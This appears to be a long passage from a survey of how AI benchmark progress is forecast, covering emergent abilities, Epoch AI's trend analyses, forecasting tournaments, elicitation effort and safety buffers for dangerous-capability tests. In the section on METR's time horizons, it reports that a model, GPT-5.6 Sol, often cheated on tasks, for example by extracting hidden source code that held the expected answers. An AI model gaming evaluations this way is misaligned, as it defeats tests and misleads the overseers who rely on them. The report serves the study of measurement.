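Ho and colleagues used a formula that captures this when they combined 38 benchmarks into one scale in 2025. It gives the score of a model with capability $C$ on a benchmark of difficulty $D$ as

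$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means that the questions are closer together in difficulty. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. If $\alpha$ is 1, the year in which a model passes the benchmark's difficulty raises the score from 43% to 57%. If $\alpha$ is 10, the same year raises it from 6% to 94%.

If $\alpha$ is 10 and the best model starts 0.8 units below the benchmark's difficulty, its scores in three successive years would be 0.03%, 8% and 95%, even though capability grew by the same amount each year. A forecaster who had seen only the first two scores could not tell how close the questions were in difficulty, and so could not predict how steep the rise would be. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a similar reason, because it has few good scores on them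 to learn from.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, researchers found many sharp rises in test scores as they scaled up language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of examples. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at about $10^{23}$ FLOP.

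Such a threshold can mislead people about what a model needs. GPT-3 did no better than chance in the standard one-example version of Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers thought the architecture or training objective might be the cause and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times as much compute.

Simple methods can also have a scale below which they don't help. Chain of thought helped LaMDA on mathematics problems only from about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and majority voting had the same threshold. Instruction fine-tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only much larger ones. Anyone who had tried these methods on a small model would have had good reason to drop them. But the thresholds aren't fixed, since another group soon got the benefit of instruction fine-tuning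 in smaller models with a different architecture.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in performance came from how the models were scored. When they scored addition by how close the digits were to correct, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, performance improved gradually with model size, Quanta Magazine reports.

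The effect is the same as in the 20-step task. If a model's loss on each digit of a five-digit answer is $L$, it gives each correct digit a probability of $e^{-L}$ and the whole answer a probability of $e^{-5L}$. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance of a fully correct answer then rises from 2% to 14%, 37% and 61%.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual improvement look sudden. On six emergent tasks, they found that loss improved while the scores were still flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because sharp rises also occurred on classification tasks, where answers cannot be partly correct.

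*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, with two continuous measures. These were the probability a model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. Like accuracy, both measures began to improve noticeably only after pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. Scoring therefore explains some of the sharp rises, probably including those in arithmetic, but not all of them.

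*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing continuously. For forecasting, the label matters less than whether anyone can use the finer measure to predict the score. Wei and colleagues could not, because the falling loss showed that the models were improving but not at what size the scores would rise.

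Later attempts to predict scores on particular tasks have had mixed results. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and adds that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that on some tasks, larger models do worse or performance shows no trend. Realistic changes to the training data, the task or the experimental setup can also change the relationship between loss and score so much that a fitted formula no longer applies.

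Prediction works better under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute under these conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that pre-training loss is also a good guide to ability as long as the pre-training data stays the same. Leading developers change their data and post-training from one model to the next, so these conditions seldom hold for the scores people most want to forecast.

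### Counting or excluding cheating

Deciding which successes to count can also produce a jump. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to estimate each model's 50% time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

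| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest figure is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

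METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. The usual rule's estimate of 11.3 hours fits that judgement, since it is close to the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. But the rule may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

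Plotting Sol under one scoring rule and earlier models under another would show a large jump that came entirely from the scoring. Many people saw a similarly misleading jump when they compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses.

### What a trend line already includes

A jump on one test usually changes an overall measure very little. If a trick adds 30 points on one of 38 benchmarks and nothing on the others, the average rises by 0.8 points.

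The main objection to the fourth premise is that it may count simple methods twice, because a trend line already includes the gains from them at their past rate. For example, a line fitted to overall scores from 2022 to early 2024 reflects chain of thought, instruction fine-tuning, voting and cleaner data, as well as the jumps on single benchmarks in those years. Further jumps of the same kind therefore aren't evidence against the trend.

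The objection is strongest when progress comes from many small gains. Suppose an index rises by an average of 8 points a year because researchers find about 20 tricks a year, at random times, each worth 0.4 points. The yearly total would typically vary by only about 1.8 points. If the same average came from one 8-point trick a year, more than a third of years would have none and others would have two or three. A trend line would still be right on average but would predict individual years poorly.

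The line would be wrong on average only if the rate itself changed. Epoch AI has looked for such a change in two analyses.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines four measures. The first, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), builds on the method of Ho and colleagues and puts models on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The second is the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and the third is an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth uses WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

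Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another was a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five accelerated smoothly at different speeds, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed the results of the following six months. It then added the next observation and repeated the process up to the present. It also checked whether leaving out individual observations changed which curve did best, and tried several ways of selecting the models.

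Progress clearly accelerated on three of the four measures, and the pair of separate lines predicted best overall. The reasoning models started higher than the trend for other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the restrictive setup WeirdML V2 uses. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

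The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. They also overlap, so they are not three independent confirmations. On each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves fit well too, so the current growth rate is uncertain. The idea of fitting separate lines came after reasoning models appeared, so nobody could have used it to forecast the change.

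### A lasting change of slope

In the second analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the ECI scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an acceleration that Epoch AI rounds to 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes is 1.3 to 3.1. METR's time horizon also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024.

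A bent line will always fit at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI also used tests that penalise the extra parameters. The bent line still scored better by a moderate margin, and it scored better in 80% to 90% of trials on randomly resampled data, depending on the test. This evidence is fairly strong but not overwhelming. When Ho and colleagues, who found an acceleration of 1.95 times with a similar method, ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one in 38% of cases on average.

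The timing of the bend in the ECI is evidence against the explanation that reasoning models caused it. The best estimate for the bend is 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval ending on 19 August, but OpenAI did not release o1-preview, the first version of o1, until 12 September. Part of this gap may arise because the fitted lines have to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden step as well as a steeper slope, the fit would have to bend early to account for the step. With these slopes, a step of only 3 points in September would move the bend back to April. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, had already raised the record by 4 points in May. Its score is uncertain by about that much, so the increase could be a real advance or noise. The acceleration in METR's time horizon came a month after o1-preview, which fits the reasoning-model explanation better.

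Missing a one-off gain leaves a forecast off by a fixed amount, while the error from missing a change of slope keeps growing. If a new method adds 5 points once, a forecaster who missed it will still be 5 points too low three years later. Someone who had extended the old ECI slope from April 2024 would have been about 7 points too low after a year and 12 by December 2025, which is more than half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. This kind of error can look small at first. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, would have only slightly underestimated the following year.

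Scores since then are the best evidence that the change was more than a one-off gain. In Epoch AI's data, o1-preview scored 135, and fourteen months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, the record at the end of 2025. The increase was about 16 points a year, or about 13 if measured from the full version of o1, which scored 142 in December 2024. If reasoning had been a one-off gain, growth should have dropped back towards 8 points a year once every leading developer had adopted it, but it had not done so by the end of 2025.

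A likely reason is that reinforcement learning gave developers something new to scale up. Repeating a prompt more than once adds little, but developers can keep increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning, the supply of checkable problems and the length of the model's reasoning, and each increase can bring a further gain. Epoch AI did not test this explanation, and it notes that several of these changes came within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. If the explanation is right, the extra growth could fade when reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to keep expanding so quickly.

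Progress may also have accelerated further. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. That estimate covers one company and draws partly on unreleased models, and METR itself says the public has to rely heavily on its judgement. Epoch AI also began using a new statistical model for the ECI in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, so later scores may not be directly comparable with those given here.

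The objection therefore defeats the fourth premise for ordinary tricks, because a trend line already includes their effects at their usual rate. It does not apply to a method that changes the rate of progress, which a trend line misses until enough new data has come in. The ECI contains one clear example of such a change in less than five years, which is too few to estimate how often they happen. A line fitted to scores since 2024 already includes the faster growth that reasoning models brought, so a forecaster who adds that growth to the line would count it twice.

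### Discontinuities in other technologies

Other technologies have a longer record than AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examines 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans and the power of explosives. It measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than expected from the past trend. If a record has been growing by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in 5 years, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years.

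Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Twelve had at least one of more than a century that was clearly not a plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Ten events caused these larger discontinuities, including nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. The larger discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, but accounted for about 14% of all progress. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

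Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a discontinuity of ten years or more. The trends were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest. AlexNet, a neural network often credited with starting the modern era of AI, won that contest in 2012. Its result is weak evidence because the earlier trend covered only two years.

A threshold of ten years is also too high for a field that moves this fast. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH in 2022, close to what forecasters had expected for 2025. Ten years of progress on the ECI at the pre-2024 rate would be 83 points, about four times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A far smaller gain would still make most near-term forecasts wrong.

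*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how gradual improvement can produce a sudden jump. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Gradual improvements show up just as suddenly on a benchmark with a difficult threshold. Grace thinks anyone following the separate trend in rocket speed could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, from aircraft to intercontinental missiles. A forecaster can do much the same with a benchmark by tracking reliability on individual steps while the overall score is still near zero.

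Single features of products, such as the size of a ship, also jumped more often than other measures, averaging 4.6 discontinuities per trend compared with 0.7. Single benchmarks and overall indices differ in a similar way, though this is only an analogy.

Even in this long record, the size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

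In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change of rate coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Reasoning models also brought both a jump and faster progress. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a sudden rise in an overall index is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, whereas a sudden rise on one benchmark may reflect only a threshold or a change in scoring.

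## Forecasting near-term gains

Extending past scores in a straight line would have predicted progress well in most recent years, but it would have failed when reasoning models changed the pace. Forecasters also use judgement, lists of known improvements and comparisons with earlier benchmarks. Since the Hypermind contest of 2021, several tournaments and surveys have tested how accurate their forecasts are, and the errors have included both overestimates and underestimates.

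### Tournaments and surveys

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared the site's combined forecasts with the answers to the 69 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023. Benchmark scores had risen faster than predicted, but computing power and the number of research papers had grown more slowly, so the forecasts showed no overall bias.

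The forecasts were also generally weak. Prieto scored them by the probability they gave to the true value, and a forecast that spread probability evenly over the whole range would score zero. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. When a forecast was too high, the true value was more often below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, four times as many results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

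Prieto saw no common cause behind the biggest misses, and none of them came from a paper that beat the record a day before the deadline. Some questions also had little to do with AI, such as a group about a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The tournament therefore supports the view that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks, but not the view that simple methods are the reason.

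In late 2022, some months after Minerva, experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions on MATH and MMLU. According to a 2023 post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters again expected too little progress, whereas Steinhardt thought the machine-learning researchers had done reasonably well. GPT-4 soon set new records on both benchmarks. Steinhardt attributed most of its gain on MATH to a larger and better base model, so scale explains this underestimate better than any single technique does.

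The tournament's oddest forecast was also about scale. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between 100 and 180 million dollars. GPT-4's compute had cost around 50 million, so they expected a twofold to fourfold increase in about eight years. The experts' initial forecasts were much higher, but they lowered them after discussion. The newsletter post forecast a run costing more than a billion dollars by 2025.

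Methods that need little compute more plausibly explain a forecasting error in a survey by AI Impacts. In mid-2022 Katja Grace asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones, such as writing a history essay for a high-school class. They expected this to take years, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later. OpenAI had made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model from its GPT-3.5 series to hold a conversation, so part of the surprise was about abilities that already existed but few people had tried to draw out. GPT-4 did the same tasks better, but it took far more compute to train.

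The website AI Digest recruited most of the 421 respondents to the survey on 2025 progress through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior and unusually confident of fast progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their good median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, are therefore evidence about well-informed optimists, not forecasters in general. Within the group, though, those who expected such machines before 2030 forecast the benchmark results no better than the rest.

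Respondents' median forecast for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read their few dozen written explanations and found two likely reasons, neither of which concerns a new technique. Some respondents called the benchmark hard and did not extend its trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because evidence of skill at cyberattacks would bring unwelcome scrutiny. The final score came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 tasks. Luck could move such a score by about 6 points either way, so it is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap.

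Reinforcement learning probably helped on Cybench too, but the forecasters knew about it by then. The record of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, shows the effect of not knowing. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 leapt ahead within two months of the benchmark's publication. A method did cause that miss, although outsiders can't tell whether o3's training was cheap.

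The survey's largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached 30.4 billion dollars against a median forecast of 16 billion. Respondents had started from an outdated figure, but even a forecast of two to three times the corrected figure of 6.4 billion would have been far too low. They also overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

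Cotra's median forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026 was 169, which continues the recent trend of about 15 points a year from 154. Her median for METR's 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, one falls below that range and two fall far above it, so her forecast could look too high or too low depending only on how cheating is treated. Cotra accounted separately for the possibility of much faster progress, with a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year.

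### Trends, first years and lists

Extending a trend works best when AI systems can already do some of the task. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this method fails badly for tasks they can't yet do at all. His example is a table from 2016 of what AI could do then. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images, so nobody could have drawn a trend line for them.

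For such tasks Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain. He assumes that the computation needed to find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's lies between what researchers have already used, at most about $10^{30}$ FLOP, and an upper limit of $10^{45}$ FLOP that he derives from evolution. If every order of magnitude in between is equally likely, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed range. An upper limit of $10^{40}$ FLOP would give 30% before the halving. The method can't forecast next year's scores, so it is more useful as a reason not to treat today's failures as permanent.

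A new benchmark has no trend of its own, so a forecaster might look at how scores on other benchmarks changed in their first year. The cases already described in this history vary so much that an average would describe none of them. LAMBADA's best score rose by about 42 points within a year, and FrontierMath's rose by 22 points within two months. On MATH, the published record didn't move for more than a year and then rose by 43 points in a day.

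Much of the difference in gains between benchmarks comes from whether anyone tried to improve scores on them. A reasonable forecast for a new benchmark would therefore give the chance that a large developer works on it within the year, and a wide range of gains if one does. The range should also account for benchmarks on which scores stayed low for years. A collection made from memory will leave these out, because people write about the benchmarks on which scores rose quickly.

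Steinhardt's forecast for 2023 relied on a list of possible improvements, with an estimate for each. Others can check each entry in such a list, and the forecaster can use it to anticipate a gain that hasn't yet affected any score. The method fails if the list omits something important, if two improvements fix the same mistakes, or if nobody applies a known improvement in time. It also requires a probability for each entry, and experiments on research ideas have shown that people are not very good at estimating these.

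### Forecasts for low and high effort

The same model can get very different scores depending on how much effort users put into drawing out its abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high effort. The low-effort forecast uses tests of 17 models in one simple harness with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. The high-effort forecast adds the best results from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of problems in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

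Their forecasts have two steps. They first fit a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. For a release date $t$,

$$z = ct + d, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ez+f)}},$$

where $z$ is the rating, and $c$, $d$, $e$ (a fitted slope outside the exponential's base) and $f$ come from past data. To test this, they repeatedly fitted the formula to older models and predicted newer ones on six other benchmarks. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead, so they show little about forecasts for a full year.

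The results at the end of 2025 allow a comparison with the forecasts for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues, low effort | The same, high effort | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | none | none | 72.6% |
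| FrontierMath | 40% | none | none | 40.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the high-effort forecast was about 6 points too high, nearly the same error as the survey's. The fitted curve has a ceiling of 100%, and many respondents also expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%. But in Epoch AI's own runs, all the models tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. A curve with a lower ceiling might have been more accurate.

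On Cybench, even the high-effort forecast was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that low and high effort gave similar results there, and thought this was probably because few people had worked on the benchmark yet. They expected high effort to reach 90% only six months before low effort, compared with almost two years on SWE-bench Verified. A high-effort forecast can include only the effort people have already made, so it is least reliable on a neglected benchmark.

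On RE-Bench, the best score passed the human baseline about a year before Pimpale and colleagues' best guess of December 2026, though within their very wide interval of August 2025 to May 2033. METR had put little effort into elicitation for the earlier scores, and the later score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignores the extra computation that reasoning models use before answering. Either that omission or the lack of earlier elicitation effort could explain the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench, and the final scores aren't enough to tell which.

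The low-effort forecasts are harder to check because they apply to the simple harness, which the published records don't cover. They are still useful when a developer reports only a low-effort score, because the gap between the two forecasts gives a rough idea of what score someone else might get from the same model.

### Predicting which idea will work

Gains from simple methods would be less surprising if experts could tell in advance which ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas from published papers. Forecasters were given a goal and two methods and had to pick the one that did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each of 45 pairs about language models, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right 48.9%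 of the time, no better than chance.

The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a program to search for related papers. This system got 64.4%, or 29 correct answers to the experts' 22. The set was small, and the experts might have done better with a week to think. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, the system got 77%. Ordinary models did about as well as chance, although the scoring was strict. An answer counted only if the model chose the same idea whichever came first, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%.

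When the more mathematically complex idea in a pair was the worse one, its complexity often misled the experts but not the fine-tuned model. Such a bias would lead researchers to underrate simple ideas in general and to be surprised when one worked. The evidence is suggestive at most, because it covers only a few dozen pairs from one field.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the approach with 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After fine-tuning, a model with only 8 billion parameters picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Past results evidently contain patterns that a model can learn. But these ideas had all done well enough to be published, and choosing the better of two is easier than predicting whether either will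 bring a large gain. Wen and colleagues' system was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas.

A forecaster most needs to know the size of a gain. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, half meant to raise the score and half to lower it. Five models then predicted the score of each changed program before anyone ran it. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and the weakest, Kimi K3, for 69%. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in score was 0.70 for Opus 5.5, so its predictions shared about half their variance with the results ($R^2 = 0.49$).

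Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any imperfect forecaster will seem too cautious about results selected for being large. A forecaster also needs to know how large a change to expect after a given prediction. The slope of actual changes on predicted ones is $R^2$ divided by the reported slope of predicted changes on actual ones, or $0.49/0.61 \approx 0.8$. So when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change was about 0.8 on average, which means its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large.

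The same effect distorts the history of AI forecasting. Anyone who collects the most famous jumps and then looks up the earlier forecasts will find those forecasts too low, even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated. A fair test has to use every question in a tournament, including those where little happened. By that test, forecasters in the Metaculus tournament still underestimated progress on benchmarks, and the 2025 survey shows mixed results.

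Searching the literature doesn't necessarily improve forecasts of experimental results. *rTaste* (2026) had six leading models each read a recent paper, propose small follow-up experiments and predict whether the results would pass a threshold the models had set. Although the models also searched the literature, their forecasts weren't measurably better than those of a model that saw only the original paper and the written plans. The study had no human forecasters for comparison.

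People may be better than models at judging which results they can predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), which covers experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, human experts were right about 5% of the time on results they considered unpredictable and about 80% on those they considered predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time in both cases. If the same holds for AI research, an expert's confidence in a particular idea is more informative than a model's.

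Predictions also get worse as the ideas change. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose changes to training recipes and used another to predict how much each change would help, based on the records of 100 real experiments. At first, the predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. As the proposals shifted towards what it rated highly, its accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than chance. One of the proposals it rated highly was a change to an optimizer that made results worse.

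When Lin and colleagues regularly ran the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the records, accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. Forecasters who choose the most promising entries from a list face a similar problem, because the entries with the highest estimates are the most likely to be overestimates. Past results are also a poor guide to ideas unlike any researchers have tested.

A researcher doesn't need to know what will work if experiments take little time and compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently people and models choose experiments. Twenty-four human experts and 20 models worked on eight new research problems under the same limit of 40 hours on one processor. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate program wrote and ran the code. At comparable scores, the best human attempt on each problem used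 2.3 times as much compute as Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. The problems also give quick, clear feedback, which favours trial and error. If the result carries over to real AI development, small improvements will arrive sooner than past trends imply, though nobody can predict which ones.

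### Combining four possible gains

A forecast depends less on whether any single idea will succeed than on how much the ideas are likely to add together. Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark, and a forecaster lists four things that might raise the score within a year: a better harness, a verifier, more reinforcement learning and cleaner training data. Each has a 30% chance of being ready in time and would add 10 points, so the expected gain is $4 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 12$ points. The forecaster adds this to today's score, for a forecast of 52%, rather than to a projection from a trend line, which would already include gains of this kind.

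If the four are independent, the chance that all of them arrive is $0.3^4$, or 0.8%. But they have a common cause, which is whether a large developer decides to work on the benchmark. Suppose there is an even chance of this. If a developer does, each improvement has a 50% chance, and if none does, each has a 10% chance. Every improvement still has a 30% chance overall, and the expected gain is still 12 points, but the distribution is different:

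| Total gain | Chance if independent | Chance with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 24.0% | 35.9% |
| 10 points | 41.2% | 27.1% |
| 20 points | 26.5% | 21.2% |
| 30 points | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| 40 points | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Correlation is a reason to widen the forecast without raising it. It increases the chance of gaining at least 30 points from 8.4% to 15.8% and makes a gain of 40 points almost four times as likely, but it also increases the chance of no gain by half.

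The forecaster might also have missed a method. A 5% chance that an unlisted method adds 30 points by itself would raise the chance of a gain of at least 30 points from 15.8% to about 20%. In this example, ignoring the common cause is a bigger mistake than leaving out the unknown method. Overlap between improvements lowers the forecast. If each improvement adds only 70% as much as the one before, all four together add about 25 points instead of 40, and the highest outcomes in the table become impossible.

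### Safety buffers

Forecasts of this kind matter most to people who must decide whether a model is safe to release. A developer tests a model once, but users can keep finding better prompts, tools and harnesses for it for years. Davidson and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use the best enhancements available when they test for dangerous abilities, and should treat the result as a lower bound. They propose a safety buffer, where protective measures begin at a lower level of ability than the one that would be dangerous.

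Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, a model passed a test task if it succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and it reached the threshold for concern if it passed half of the tasks. Even at a 10% success rate, someone who can make 22 independent attempts at a task has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

Later improvements could also raise the rate itself. Odds are a convenient way to compare such gains, because they allow for the fact that a rate can't exceed 100%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and 50% means even odds. If a developer would be worried by a success rate of 50%, a threshold of 10% leaves room for a ninefold improvement. Gains from earlier in this history give an idea of how much room that is:

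| Improvement | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step", Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | 67.3% | 81.4% | 2.1 |
| The best public harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning instead of ordinary post-training, DeepSeek-V3-Base on the AIME | 39.2% | 77.9% | 5.5 |
| Mathematical training and voting, PaLM on MATH | 8.8% | 50.3% | 10.5 |

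A ninefold buffer would have covered three of the four improvements, but not Minerva's over PaLM, nor two or three of the smaller ones combined if their effects multiplied. The harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 98.6% would count as a more than fortyfold improvement, although this conversion is approximate because the scores also reflect how few actions a model takes. These are all famous successes, and a typical enhancement would do less.

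Evaluators have also begun to report more than one figure for the same model, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra and METR for GPT-5.6 Sol. The spread between the figures gives anyone setting a buffer evidence they need about how far a single test might understate a model's capabilities. Reporting several figures does not itself provide a buffer, because they all describe what the model can do with today's methods.

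The size of the buffer should depend on what the developer can do after release. If users reach a model only through the company's servers, Davidson and colleagues suggest, the company can monitor use and restrict a feature or cut off access when someone finds a dangerous enhancement. It can then manage with a smaller buffer. A company that has published a model's weights can't do this, so it has to allow in advance for everything that others might add. Rules that apply only to large training runs would miss most of these additions, which need little compute.

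Critics can fairly object that the size of the buffer is arbitrary. Nobody knows how much future methods will improve capabilities in total, so a developer could defend a factor of two or a factor of a hundred. A buffer that is too large would delay useful products and might lead companies to ignore the threshold altogether. Davidson and colleagues call for research on how quickly enhancements improve and whether their combined effect has a ceiling.

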